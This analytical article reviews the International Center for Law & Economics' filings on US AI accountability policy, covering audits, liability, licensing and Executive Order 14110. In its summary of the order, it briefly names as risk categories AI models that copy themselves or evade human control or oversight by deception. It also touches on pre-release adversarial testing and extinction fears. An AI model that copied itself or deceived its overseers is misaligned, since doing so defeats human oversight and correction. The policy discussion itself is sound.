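# The International Center for Law &amp; Economics on US federal AI accountability policy

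## ICLE, the federal inquiries, and its case against a general law of AI

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) is a nonprofit research organisation in Portland, Oregon. Since 2023 it has responded to a series of US federal inquiries into artificial intelligence. The first was a Commerce Department inquiry into AI accountability, meaning how developers and users of AI show that their systems are lawful and safe, and how they answer for harm. ICLE argues that existing law can handle most of that harm, that courts and specialised agencies should deal with it case by case, and that the United States needs neither a general law of AI nor a central agency to enforce one.

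"Law and economics" is a school of legal thought that treats a legal rule as a change in people's incentives and judges it by its costs and benefits. *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics* (Fruits, Sperry and Stout, 2025) gives the school's test for regulation: a rule should correct a demonstrated market failure, suit that failure, and have benefits that exceed its costs. A market failure is a case where ordinary buying and selling leaves people worse off than they need be, as when a factory's smoke harms neighbours who have no say in its prices. Much of ICLE's position on AI follows from the fact that this test requires regulators to justify a rule before adopting it but does not require developers to justify a product.

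According to a note in the same filing, ICLE receives money from companies, foundations and individuals, including firms whose interests align with the ideas in its work and firms whose interests conflict with them. Unless ICLE notes otherwise, this support is general and unrestricted. The note doesn't list donors or amounts, so readers cannot tell from it whether AI developers contribute or how much.

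### The 2023 inquiry and what followed

The first inquiry came from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy. On 13 April 2023 it published a request for comment in the Federal Register (2023), asking the public 34 questions to inform a planned report. NTIA wanted to know which policies, voluntary or compulsory, would give outsiders reliable evidence that AI systems are lawful, effective and safe. The questions included what audits (examinations of a system against a stated standard) are for, who should pay for them, and whether the lack of a federal AI law hindered accountability.

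NTIA defined its subject very broadly. It borrowed a definition of an AI system as any engineered system that, given some objectives, produces predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence a real or virtual environment. It also included automated systems that could affect the public's rights, opportunities or access to important services. ICLE's main complaint starts from this definition.

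NTIA (2023) counted roughly 1,447 written replies. The inquiry's final report, *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (NTIA 2024), counted about 1,250 from private individuals. About 175 came from organisations or people writing on their behalf, and close to half of those were from industry.

ICLE replied to NTIA's first inquiry on 12 June 2023, the last day for comments. In *Response of the International Center for Law & Economics*, Stout, Albrecht and colleagues (2023) set out the general argument that ICLE has used ever since. Less than a month later, Stout (2023) condensed it for the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) in a submission also titled *Response of the International Center for Law & Economics*, and attached the original. Stout, Manne and Corbeille (2023) next submitted *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics* to the Copyright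 Office. NTIA then opened a second inquiry, on models whose weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) anyone can download, and Stout (2024) responded with a submission also titled *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*.

Later in 2024, ICLE commented on draft guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) about the misuse of "dual-use foundation models", the government's term for large general-purpose models that someone could use in seriously dangerous ways. ICLE (2025) wrote to OSTP about the White House's planned AI Action Plan and again warned against thinking of AI too broadly. Fruits and his co-authors wrote to the same office that October.

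| Date | Author | Agency and docket | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 July 2023 | Stout | OSTP-TECH-2023-0007 | National priorities for AI |
| 30 October 2023 | Stout and colleagues | Copyright Office, 2023-6 | AI and copyright |
| 27 March 2024 | Stout | NTIA-2023-0009 | Models with downloadable weights |
| 2024 | ICLE | NIST, draft AI 800-1 | Misuse of dual-use foundation models |
| 14 March 2025 | ICLE | OSTP, AI Action Plan | Federal AI strategy |
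| 27 October 2025 | Fruits and colleagues | OSTP-TECH-2025-0067 | Federal rules that hinder AI |

### One word for unlike technologies

Stout and colleagues begin their June 2023 argument by pointing out that NTIA's definition of AI could cover virtually all software. Even a narrower reading would group language models, image generators and programs that recommend films together, though engineers build them differently and people use them for different things. ICLE calls writing one set of rules for all of them regulatory overaggregation, in which lawmakers focus on an abstract category and overlook the differences within it.

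ICLE expects a law this broad to burden harmless programs. It also expects the law to miss some real harms, because officials would need simple rules to administer it. ICLE objects on democratic grounds too, because a law that claims to deal with "AI" but in fact governs most software reaches far beyond what its drafters have told the public.

Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, had made a similar point about the internet in 1996. A course on "the law of the horse" could collect every case about selling horses, racing them and getting kicked by them, but its students would understand the law less well than students of contract and tort, the law of civil wrongs. Stout and colleagues think a "law of AI" would be no more useful. They also cite the Obama administration's decision in 2011 not to regulate nanotechnology as a single category, on the reasoning that small scale matters only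 where it changes the risks and benefits of a particular application.

ICLE uses privacy as a warning against a general law of AI. Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis argued in 1890 for a right "to be let alone", which resembles a property right in one's own image and information. That idea fits some cases, but it fits badly when someone publishes intimate pictures of a former partner, where the injury includes distress and a ruined reputation, or when a phone company's location data reaches bounty hunters, where the danger is stalking and physical attack. A single privacy law would tend to serve such different victims poorly. ICLE favors the model of intellectual property. The United States has separate statutes for copyright, patents and trademarks and no general law over them, yet courts still apply useful ideas from one field in another.

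The privacy example is weaker than it looks because the United States has no general federal privacy law. NTIA asked commenters whether that gap was a barrier to accountability. The example describes how an overaggregated law might fail, but doesn't document an actual failure. The two injuries that Stout and colleagues describe both happened in a country that already regulates privacy piecemeal.

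A direct reply to the whole argument is that a law can define AI broadly without imposing the same duties on every system. In its Federal Register notice, NTIA acknowledged that the right method would probably depend on a system's risk, sector and use, and it asked commenters whether regulation should be sectoral, cross-sectoral or both. In its 2024 report, NTIA likewise expected accountability to take different forms in different sectors. ICLE's own preferred instruments are broader than anything NTIA proposed. Negligence law requires reasonable care from drivers and surgeons alike, and few people think that breadth makes it unworkable. The important thing is that a rule's demands vary with the danger, and a general statute can provide for that.

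The European Union's AI Act, still a draft in June 2023, did vary its duties. It banned some uses, put strict requirements on "high-risk" ones and asked for documentation and transparency from others. Stout and colleagues object that regulators cannot sort risks into abstract categories in advance without a good deal of arbitrariness, which is a better argument than ICLE's complaint about definitions. Their example is predictive policing. If the police could get 80 per cent of the same results from public data and a spreadsheet, would the harm lie in the AI or in the practice? The example shows that a ban on one tool can miss what worries people. But a legislature could respond by regulating the practice whatever the tool, and it would have to do so before anyone sued. ICLE has remained hostile to the Act, and according to its *Spotlight* (2025), its comments to the US Trade Representative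 listed the Act among barriers to American exports.

### Harms and wrongdoers

ICLE argues that the law should act on tangible harm, not on whether something falls into the category of AI. Officials should first identify an injury, then ask whether existing law covers it, and write new rules only where it does not. In the July 2023 filing, Stout calls this "harm-based, rather than risk-based" regulation, because it addresses known or likely injuries rather than trying to prevent everything a technology might do.

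ICLE's standard illustration is the camera. If it had been invented last year, people could list many ways to abuse it, from secret filming to scouting a house before a burglary. Stout and colleagues argue that a licensing code for all photography would still be absurd, because the law can punish the voyeur and the burglar directly. They would treat AI the same way. A property developer who uses it to screen out homebuyers by race breaks anti-discrimination law, and a criminal who uses ChatGPT to defraud people commits fraud.

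On tools that make wrongdoing easier, ICLE cites the Betamax case of 1984, in which film and television companies sued Sony because customers used its video recorder to copy broadcasts. The Supreme Court ruled for Sony by five votes to four. It held that recording a programme to watch later was fair use, and that Sony was not liable for its customers' infringements because the machine was capable of "substantial noninfringing uses". Infringement stayed illegal, and Congress created no special regime for video recorders. ICLE accepts some exceptions. Many states ban switchblades and throwing stars outright because, Stout and colleagues say, these weapons have hardly any use in most settings except to break the law.

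The test compares how likely harmful uses are with how likely harmless ones are. That works for video recorders, whose worst misuse is an illegal copy, but much less well when harms differ greatly in size. Suppose a tool has a million uses, and all but one produce one unit of benefit each, while the remaining one does ten million units of damage. Almost every use is good, but the tool does about ten times as much harm as good. An economist would normally multiply the probability of each outcome by its magnitude, so the share of lawful uses alone is very little help in judging the tool.

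ICLE uses deepfakes, realistic false images or recordings of real people, as an example of how existing law can handle new technology. Stout and colleagues argue that New York victims did not need a proposed state bill on deepfakes because they could already sue for defamation, intentional infliction of emotional distress, or unjust enrichment, or under the federal statute against false endorsements. Anyone who owned the copyright in the original picture could also sue for infringement. ICLE regards deepfakes as a modern kind of forgery and fears that a new statute would create conflicts with these existing laws.

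These legal claims exist, and legislators should know about them before drafting anything, but they may not be enough. All of them require a defendant whom the victim can find, and the copyright claim does not help someone who did not take the picture. In a note on intimate images elsewhere in the same filing, Stout and colleagues also concede that putting a money value on emotional distress rarely satisfies the people involved. This concession weakens their argument that victims of deepfake pornography can go to court for damages.

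### Counting the benefits

Because Stout and colleagues say accountability comes down to cost-benefit analysis, ICLE's approach requires officials to count the gains a rule would prevent. Some of these gains are hard to see. A copywriter who loses work to ChatGPT is easier to notice than a firm that can now do in-house what it used to buy, or a person who starts a business with less money than it would have taken before.

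They cite two economic studies. William Nordhaus estimated that between 1948 and 2001 producers kept only a minuscule fraction of the social returns from technological advances, and that consumers received most of the rest. If AI follows that pattern, the public loses much more than the developer when a rule stops a product. The other study gives an example of a precaution causing deaths. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi found that after Japan turned away from nuclear power following the Fukushima accident, energy use fell and deaths rose as a result.

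Any serious analysis should include both points, but neither is about AI, and Stout and colleagues do not quantify the benefits or harms of any AI system. A developer that captures little of the benefit its system brings to others may also bear little of the harm, in which case the market gives it too little reason to be careful. ICLE's own test recognises this kind of market failure. Counting benefits properly therefore does not by itself favour waiting.

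### Harm that comes before the law

Case-by-case law mostly acts after someone is hurt, which is a well-known weakness. That is often tolerable for a misleading advertisement or a faulty product, because a court can order payment and the next seller takes note. But this is no remedy for a harm that kills a great many people or that nobody can undo, and the lesson for the next developer may come too late. NTIA had asked a similar question, whether accountability measures could deal with systemic and collective risks.

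ICLE's best response is that developers have their own reasons to avoid disaster. In March 2024 Stout pointed to Google's Gemini, which had generated historically inaccurate pictures, such as ethnically diverse US senators from the 1800s. Google switched the feature off to fix it, and Stout cites a report that the affair cost the company $96 billion in market value. He expects that if a chatbot revealed how to build a weapon, its developers would likewise treat this as a bug and fix it. He also expects AI risks to emerge one at a time, so policymakers can respond to each as it appears.

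The disagreement depends on that last expectation. If harms arrive one at a time and on a modest scale, waiting for evidence does little damage and produces better rules. Gemini was such a case, because the error was public within days, it hurt Google more than anyone else, and Google could turn the feature off. Stout's filing, however, was about models whose weights are published. A developer cannot recall the copies of those weights, so the repair he relies on is not available.

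In its comments to NIST later that year, ICLE accepted a limited risk-based approach as second best, though it still wanted regulation to rest on observed harm and still called many of AI's risks "largely hypothetical". The approach it had in mind was NTIA's test of marginal risk for models with downloadable weights. Under that test, a risk counts only if it differs in size between open and closed models, if it is greater than the risk from other AI models or from technologies without AI, and if future models would add it to the risks that released models already pose. The standard is demanding, but its third condition requires officials to judge models that do not yet exist, which nobody can do from observed harm alone.

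### General intelligence and extinction

In a 2023 filing, Stout and colleagues rejected the case for new regulation based on fears of human extinction from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system able to learn any intellectual task that a person can. They treated these fears separately from ordinary worries about crime, discrimination and lost jobs. They argued that existing systems were "essentially just advanced prediction engines" for text or pixels, nowhere near AGI, and that joining a few thousand of them together was very unlikely to produce it by accident. A footnote in the filing qualifies this by mentioning the suggestion that language models might be a first step towards AGI.

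A few weeks earlier, AI scientists and other public figures had signed a one-sentence statement, published by the Center for AI Safety, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Stout and colleagues called such rhetoric "irresponsible", partly because they feared that constant alarm would numb the public and leave less support for legal changes that actual harms would one day require. That argument does not depend on whether the risk is real. They conceded that it was "theoretically possible" that their presumption would need to be reconsidered as the technology progressed.

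The phrase "prediction engine" was always a weak reason for confidence, because it describes how engineers train a language model and sets no limit on what the trained model can do. Fruits and colleagues' 2025 survey of the technology included language models that generate computer code as well as text. A model that writes software is still predicting text in this sense, so a regulator cannot use the label to judge how capable or dangerous a system is.

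ICLE had not changed its position by the spring of 2026. When the White House published a national framework for AI that March, ICLE (2026) issued a statement in which Stout praised its "focus on harms rather than speculative risks", echoing ICLE's language from 2023. Its reasons have changed a little, though. In 2023 ICLE was confident that AI was not heading anywhere near AGI, but in October 2025 Fruits and colleagues based their case for delay on great uncertainty about where the technology might go. The newer premise is easier to defend but gives less support to the old conclusion, because people who do not know which path AI will take cannot easily rule out the worst one.

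## Audits before release or liability after harm

Most of NTIA's questions in 2023 concerned what developers should show before anyone suffers harm, but ICLE was more interested in who should pay afterwards. In its June 2023 filing, ICLE argued against making developers explain what their systems do and suggested that NTIA study a stricter form of liability instead.

### Explaining an output

Explainability is the degree to which people can learn why an AI system produced a given output. NTIA had borrowed a government list of the qualities of "trustworthy AI" that included explainability, and Stout and colleagues urged the agency to resist the idea. They argue that it is very hard, and perhaps impossible, to explain clearly how a language model or an image generator produced a particular output. They rely on a 2019 briefing in which the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, said that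 even the developers of such systems find them difficult to understand.

ICLE also doubts that users want explanations. Few people care whether a programmer wrote their software in C++ or Java, and ICLE sees no more reason for them to care whether a product predicts text with ChatGPT or by some other method. If the product fails, what matters is the failure and who is responsible for it.

Stout and colleagues worry that a strict transparency duty "could essentially make advanced machine-learning techniques illegal". Machine-learning systems often make inferences that nobody can replicate or easily explain to a reviewer, so a firm that had to explain each one could not lawfully use them. ICLE is less concerned about duties to disclose training data, at least for image generators, which may well have been trained on copyrighted pictures. But a firm that trains a model on its own records might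 have to reveal trade secrets. If regulators require some disclosure, Stout and colleagues would have them review the development process, the system's inputs and the general guidelines its developers followed. They suspect that even this would do little to show how a system produces its outputs.

The argument about users leaves out people affected by AI that others use. When a bank buys a credit-scoring model, the bank is the user, and it may be satisfied with a black box that predicts defaults well. An applicant the bank turns down has much more reason to want an explanation. The legal concern applies only to a rule that demands a full account of the system's inner workings. An auditor can measure how often a model is wrong, and for whom, without knowing how it works.

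Stout and colleagues concede that the presence of AI becomes "analytically necessary" when someone has to diagnose what went wrong. This concession is important because their organisation prefers lawsuits to audits, and a court can examine a failed system only if someone kept its test results, its inputs and a record of which version was running. A firm that expects a lawsuit may prefer not to keep them.

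### The case for checking first

In its *Recommendations to the US Department of Commerce (NTIA)* (2023), the AI Policy and Governance Working Group argues, by contrast, that AI is not inherently trustworthy. Those who design and deploy it must therefore demonstrate that their products are safe and effective, and keep doing so for as long as the products are in use.

Many other commenters wanted compulsory checks. *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Ellen Goodman, 2024), the full text of NTIA's final report, cites a request for mandatory audits from the AFL-CIO, the main US federation of trade unions. The AI developer Anthropic recommended that the government require pre-release adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. The accounting firm PwC wanted companies to disclose any outside assurance they had obtained or state that they had obtained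 none. PwC sells assurance, so it would gain from the rule. OpenAI and the US Chamber of Commerce were among those who preferred voluntary commitments.

According to Goodman, the working group also suggested that federal agencies hire an independent evaluator when they buy an AI system. This would avoid a problem that the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, raised about private audits. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor has little reason to pick a rigorous one.

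Some of the industry's harshest critics also had doubts about audits. In August 2023 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, published a framework with Accountable Tech and AI Now. The three groups predicted that self-regulation would fail, as would any regime that relied mainly on audits, especially audits that companies carry out themselves or buy from contractors. They wrote that such regimes "tend to further empower industry leaders" and overburden small businesses. The Center for American Progress (2023), a think tank, expected audits and assessments to play a key role at first but thought they were not enough on their own.

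ICLE makes much the same complaint about compliance costs and small firms but concludes that the government should ask for less, whereas EPIC and its partners wanted rules that depend less on companies' cooperation. A legislature could also respond to a weak audit by making it independent or by restricting the product directly, so the weakness alone is not an argument for liability.

### What NTIA recommended

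Goodman describes accountability as a chain in which developers disclose information, evaluators use it to test the developers' claims, and courts, regulators or customers then impose consequences. On this view, audits and liability depend on each other. NTIA likewise argues that disclosure does not make a company accountable unless somebody can act on what it reveals.

The report's strongest recommendation was that federal agencies require independent evaluations and inspections of high-risk AI systems "as needed", in some cases both before release and during use. Agencies should also write guidelines for audits and auditors. Goodman recommends standard, plain-language disclosures about a system's training data, performance, limits and testing, perhaps in a format like a nutrition label. Agencies could begin this work without new legislation.

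Alan Davidson, then head of NTIA, told reporters that the government should require audits of the highest-risk systems, such as those directly affecting people's physical safety or health. According to Roll Call's *US agency calls for audits of AI systems to ensure accountability* (2024), he compared them with the financial audits of public companies. Financial auditors work from widely accepted accounting principles, but Goodman acknowledges that AI auditors had no comparable standards, that too few people had the necessary skills, and that the firms paying for audits might capture the auditors.

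Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation objected to the cost of independent audits. In a statement printed in ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024), she said that policy should encourage businesses to hire more AI developers and engineers rather than spend the money on auditors and lawyers. She preferred voluntary frameworks because firms can adapt them as the technology changes.

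NTIA was much more cautious about liability. It recommended that agencies work with interested parties on how to apply existing liability rules to AI and supplement them where needed. In its chapter on the subject, *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), NTIA calls the question of how AI liability should operate largely beyond the report's scope and expects courts, agencies and legislatures to work it out over time.

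At least two notes in that chapter cite ICLE's comment. One lists views on whether current liability law is enough, and quotes ICLE's advice to examine how AI will interact with the existing legal system. The other cites ICLE's criticism of the European Union's draft AI Act. Neither mentions ICLE's suggestion about strict liability, even though the chapter discusses what place strict liability should have.

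### Strict liability and the cheapest precaution

At the end of their discussion of explainability, Stout and colleagues write that NTIA might do better to study what strict liability or product liability for AI would look like. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless. Product liability law holds manufacturers and sellers responsible for injuries from defective products. Stout and colleagues favour these regimes because they put the burden on AI developers to make sure their products behave properly and assure consumers of a remedy.

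There is a good economic argument for liability after harm. A regulator who orders a particular precaution has to know that it works, whereas a firm that must pay for every injury has a reason to find the best precaution on its own. Strict liability also makes explainability less important, because the victim does not have to show what the developer did wrong. The victim must still show that the product caused the harm and, under product liability, usually that it was defective.

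A year later ICLE was much less keen. NIST addressed its draft guidance on misuse to the developers of foundation models, on which other firms build their products. ICLE objected that the draft appeared to make these developers broadly liable without considering how much control they had over others' use of their models. It proposed placing liability on the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply, an idea it traces to the economists Ronald Coase and Harold Demsetz.

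Suppose that a developer supplies a model to a deployer, a business that builds it into a product, and that misuse of the product causes an expected loss of $10 to outsiders. Preventing the loss would cost the developer $15 or the deployer $4. If the deployer is liable, it will spend $4 to avoid paying $10. If only the developer is strictly liable, it will pay the $10 rather than spend $15 on prevention, and the deployer will do nothing, so the harm will still happen, although the victims will be compensated.

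| Who is liable | What happens | Cost of precautions and harm |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | The deployer prevents the harm | $4 |
| Developer, strictly, with no bargain | The developer pays for the harm | $10 |
| Developer, strictly, with a bargain | The developer pays the deployer to prevent it | $4 |
| Either party, but only if careless | The deployer prevents the harm | $4 |

Both firms can gain from a bargain. If the developer pays the deployer $6 to take the precaution, the developer saves $4 and the deployer makes $2. Any price between $4 and $10 would work, as long as negotiating the deal and checking that the deployer keeps to it cost less than the $6 the firms would gain together. Large companies with a contract might manage this easily. But the developer of a model that anyone can download usually has no contract with its deployers and may not know who they are.

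A duty of reasonable care leads to the right result here without requiring the parties to bargain. A court would blame a deployer that refused to spend $4 to avoid a $10 loss, but not a developer that declined to spend $15. ICLE recommends roughly this approach, with courts deciding case by case and imposing a duty to take reasonable measures against foreseeable risks, given the control each party has.

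Different numbers can easily reverse this result. Suppose that 100 deployers use the same model, each with an expected loss of $10, and that a $15 repair by the developer protects all of them. Separate precautions would cost the deployers $400 in total, so the developer is the least-cost avoider by a wide margin. ICLE is right that a hospital may know much more about the dangers of its own software than the company that trained the underlying model. But some dangers are present wherever the model is used, and for those it makes sense to look first at the developer. Policymakers cannot determine from the least-cost-avoider principle which kind of danger is more common.

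ICLE's 2024 comments are hard to reconcile with its 2023 proposal that NTIA study strict liability. In 2024 ICLE called strict liability "particularly ill-suited for vast swathes of the AI ecosystem" and advised policymakers to be sceptical of presuming that every foundation-model developer is liable. The two filings would be consistent if the seller of a finished product were strictly liable and the developer of the model inside it were liable only for negligence. The 2023 filing gives this reading some support, because it treats the finished product as the proper level of analysis. But it also says that the burden should fall on "AI developers", and ICLE does not draw the distinction itself. Since ICLE had proposed only a study in 2023, it may simply have changed its mind.

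### When victims cannot prove their case or collect

Liability prevents harm only if firms expect to pay for it. If, in the original example, only one victim in three can prove that the deployer's product caused the harm, the deployer's expected bill falls from $10 to about $3.33. That is less than the $4 cost of preventing the harm, so the deployer takes no precaution.

This problem is likely to be common with AI. NTIA notes, as the Center for Democracy and Technology did in its comment, that people who suffer discrimination in hiring or lending may struggle to recognise that an AI system was involved, let alone prove it. A rejected applicant may also not know what data the system learned from or how it treated similar people. Attorneys general from 23 states and territories asked for disclosure of the key elements of high-risk systems partly for this reason. Disclosure can also help defendants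 judge which practices they will be able to defend in court.

A firm may also be too poor to pay. Suppose the $10 expected loss is a one-in-a-million chance of a $10 million disaster, and the deployer has $3 million in assets. It can lose at most $3 million, so its expected bill is $3, and again it has no financial reason to spend $4. The problem gets worse as disasters get larger and rarer. A small firm with a widely used product could do far more damage than it could pay for.

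Lawmakers have partial remedies. Courts could triple damages when only a third of victims are likely to sue successfully, but this does not help when the defendant cannot pay. A legislature could require firms to carry insurance, but an insurer would want to inspect a system before setting a price, which would be something like an audit before release, and no insurer can cover a loss of unlimited size. ICLE does not address these difficulties in its comments to NIST. In the economics of law, these difficulties are standard reasons for adding safety rules to liability, and they are strongest for the severe misuse that NIST's guidance was about.

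### Safe harbours and the claim about audits

In its March 2025 comments on the White House's planned AI Action Plan, ICLE accepted more disclosure than it had before. It recommended "minimum transparency standards appropriate to each category of AI application", so long as they did not create a "cottage industry for AI compliance lawyers". It would also have accepted closer scrutiny of high-risk uses in fields such as health care and criminal justice, together with safe harbours (protection from liability or enforcement) for developers who follow recognised good practice in good faith.

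Seven months later, Fruits and colleagues wrote that costly procedures such as safety protocols, disclosures and audits "have little correlation to safety". They cite no study for this. They make the claim while arguing that state AI laws bring few local benefits. A footnote on the same page repeats ICLE's March recommendation of minimum transparency standards.

The claim is also hard to reconcile with their other proposals in the filing. They want agencies to offer safe harbours for "specified testing and monitoring practices" and to publish model documents for firms to fill in. For medical software that keeps learning after its release, they suggest that the Food and Drug Administration approve a manufacturer's testing and monitoring arrangements instead of reviewing each update. That approval would be a government inspection of safety protocols. If such protocols had little to do with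 safety, approving them would be a poor reason to skip the reviews.

ICLE could reply that a safe harbour is optional and that firms need predictable rules. That is a reasonable case for making procedures voluntary, but it holds only if the procedures work and someone can check whether a firm followed them. Safe harbours for AI companies had found little support in the 2023 inquiry. According to NTIA, only a small minority of commenters discussed the subject. Some doubted that companies should get this protection for harms their systems cause, while a number wanted it for researchers who test AI systems in good faith.

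New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 could be used to test the claim about audits. The law requires bias audits of automated tools whose outputs are a substantial factor in employment decisions. Fruits and colleagues discuss it as a compliance burden and give no evidence about its effect on hiring. A fair test would measure separately whether employers obtain the audits and whether the audited tools then treat applicants more equally. If many employers ignored the law, that would be evidence of poor enforcement but very little evidence about what an audit can achieve. Even a good result would not settle whether audits can find dangerous capabilities in a general-purpose model, because it would concern discrimination in hiring.

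### Reasons for refusing credit

ICLE's doubts about explanation bear on lending, where the law already requires it. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulations, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific reasons. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency for consumer lending, said that this duty applies even when lenders use complex algorithms, and that a model's opacity is no excuse.

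Fruits and colleagues call this a mismatch between old rules and new technology. Deep neural networks do not produce reasons for their decisions, so a lender must give up the model, construct an explanation afterwards, or invest in tools that can explain any model. Each option costs money, and a lender that gives up a better model may misjudge more borrowers. This is a weaker claim than ICLE's 2023 warning that explanation might be impossible. The source Fruits and colleagues cite on the opacity of neural networks is a survey of methods for explaining them.

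Some of these methods need no access to the model's inner workings. A lender can change one item in an application, such as the applicant's existing debt, leave everything else the same, and see whether the model's decision changes. This doesn't show how the network computes its answer, but the result can still be useful to the applicant. A simple test may mislead, however, when several items matter in combination. In a briefing that ICLE cited in 2023, the Royal Society warned that convincing but misleading explanations can give users false confidence.

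Fruits and colleagues propose that Congress let lenders meet the duty with explanations that satisfy set documentation and testing standards, even if the model is not fully interpretable. How much this would loosen the law depends on the standards. They could be quite demanding if an explanation must correctly predict how the model would respond to a changed application, but not if lenders only have to keep a file describing the explanation software.

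They defend the change by saying that no method of producing reasons directly serves the law's underlying goal, which they take to be similar approval rates for similarly qualified people in different groups. But reasons also help individuals. An applicant whose credit file wrongly contains a stranger's unpaid loan needs to know that the loan was the problem. A lender could treat every group equally on average and still turn that person down.

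## Federal power over AI developers: licensing, the 2023 executive order and the 2026 review of new models

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that the United States needed a central AI regulator. Speakers at the hearing also supported letting that regulator issue licences, which would require companies to get government permission before developing or releasing an AI system. Stout and colleagues opposed both ideas in their filing to NTIA the following month.

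### The case against a licence

Supporters of a central regulator pointed out that railways and nuclear power have their own regulators. Stout and colleagues reply that those industries are fairly uniform, whereas AI is a general-purpose tool, more like chemicals or combustion engines. No single agency licenses every use of chemicals. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration deals with workers' exposure to dangerous substances, and consumer-protection bodies deal with adulterated goods. ICLE doubts that a central AI agency could understand both hospitals and transport well enough to write sensible licence terms for them.

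Licensing would also delay the sale of new products, and perhaps the correction of faults in products already on sale. Stout and colleagues expect long delays, because an agency that cannot settle a difficult trade-off will tend to hold the product back. They fear that foreign competitors would pull ahead in the meantime. They accept that licences may suit a few narrow uses, such as military weapons.

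Chemicals are an awkward example for ICLE because Congress left most of their uses to other agencies but still had the Environmental Protection Agency examine new substances before they went on sale. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, a company that wants to manufacture a new chemical must generally notify the EPA and wait for its review. A similar arrangement for AI would leave hospital software to health regulators and have one body examine only the most capable new models, whose dangers depend much less on which industry buys them. ICLE's point about specialised knowledge is a weak argument against such a limited licence, though it is a good one against licensing every use of AI.

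Licensing would still cause delays, though the terms of a licence could reduce them. If regulators approved a developer's testing arrangements in advance, as Fruits and colleagues suggested for medical software, the developer could fix faults quickly.

### Raising rivals' costs

Stout and colleagues also warn that a central regulator could protect OpenAI from competition. A large firm can gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more. Economists call this "raising rivals' costs." ICLE says the effect on competitors would be the same even if Altman asked for regulation in good faith.

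Their first example is a rule that costs $1 million a year to comply with. Suppose one firm sells 10 million units a year and another sells 100,000. The rule costs the large firm $0.10 a unit and the small one $10. If both previously made $5 profit a unit, the large firm's yearly profit falls from $50 million to $49 million, while the small firm's $500,000 profit becomes a $500,000 loss and it probably closes. The large firm benefits overall if the customers it gains, or the higher prices it can now charge, bring in more than $1 million.

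ICLE takes another example from the economist Oliver Williamson, who studied a lawsuit over an alleged conspiracy between a coal company and the miners' union to raise wages. Williamson showed that a dominant firm could profit from higher wages if they raised its smaller competitors' costs by more than its own. In ICLE's version, the small firms' costs determine the market price. If a rule adds $2 to their cost per unit, the dominant firm can raise its price by as much as $2.

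Suppose the dominant firm sells a million units at a profit of $5 each, and the rule adds $0.50 to its cost per unit. If the price rises by the full $2, its profit per unit rises to $6.50, and it earns more than before unless its sales fall by more than about 23 per cent. Stout and colleagues say that the firm can profit so long as its price rises by more than its costs, but they leave out the customers who stop buying. For the firm to gain, the small firms must also be the ones that set the price, and no foreign or exempt competitor can be able to keep selling at the old price.

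Williamson's mechanism works only if a rule makes each additional unit more expensive to produce. A fixed cost of $1 million a year does not do that, so a small firm that stays in business has no new reason to raise its price. It helps the large firm only by driving competitors out or discouraging new ones. Testing a model and writing reports about it are mostly fixed costs, so ICLE's worry about AI is mainly about entry, and the $2 example adds little to it.

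Lawmakers can respond by exempting small firms. If the rule applied only above a million units a year, the firm selling 100,000 would pay nothing. But a firm just under the limit would have a reason to stop growing, and a small firm can still build a dangerous model. It may be better to base the threshold on how much the model costs to build. A $1 million compliance bill would add 1 per cent to the costs of a developer that spends $100 million on training but triple the costs of one that spends $500,000. A threshold between the two would exempt the smaller developer.

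ICLE argues that compliance costs are a barrier to entry, but it offers no measurement of this effect for AI. Its 2023 filing doesn't estimate what an AI rule would cost or how many firms it would keep out. Fruits and colleagues repeated the argument in 2025, but the figure they gave was an estimate of the cost of differing state privacy laws.

### What the 2023 order required

President Biden's *Executive Order 14110*, signed on 30 October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to make certain developers report to the government, but it did not require them to obtain a licence. It relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence.

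The duty fell on companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to do so. They had to report on:

- their training activities, and how they protected them against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they secured them;
- the results of adversarial tests, and what they had done to make the model safer.

Until NIST wrote guidance on testing, companies had to report any tests they had run on whether a model could help people acquire biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, influence real or virtual events, or copy itself. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

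The order defined a dual-use foundation model as one that was trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from raw data without human labels), had at least tens of billions of parameters, and was applicable across a wide range of contexts. The model also had to perform very well, or be easy to modify so that it would, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The order's examples were helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight" by deception.

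Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, reporting applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The threshold for computing clusters was a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster of that size running at full speed would take about eleven and a half days to reach 10²⁶ operations.

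### Stout's response, checked against the text

ICLE's director of innovation policy responded two days after Biden signed the executive order, in a post on the blog Truth on the Market titled *Biden’s AI Executive Order Sees Dangers Around Every Virtual Corner*. Stout (2023) accepted that transparency was a reasonable goal but argued that the reporting rules could do more harm than good.

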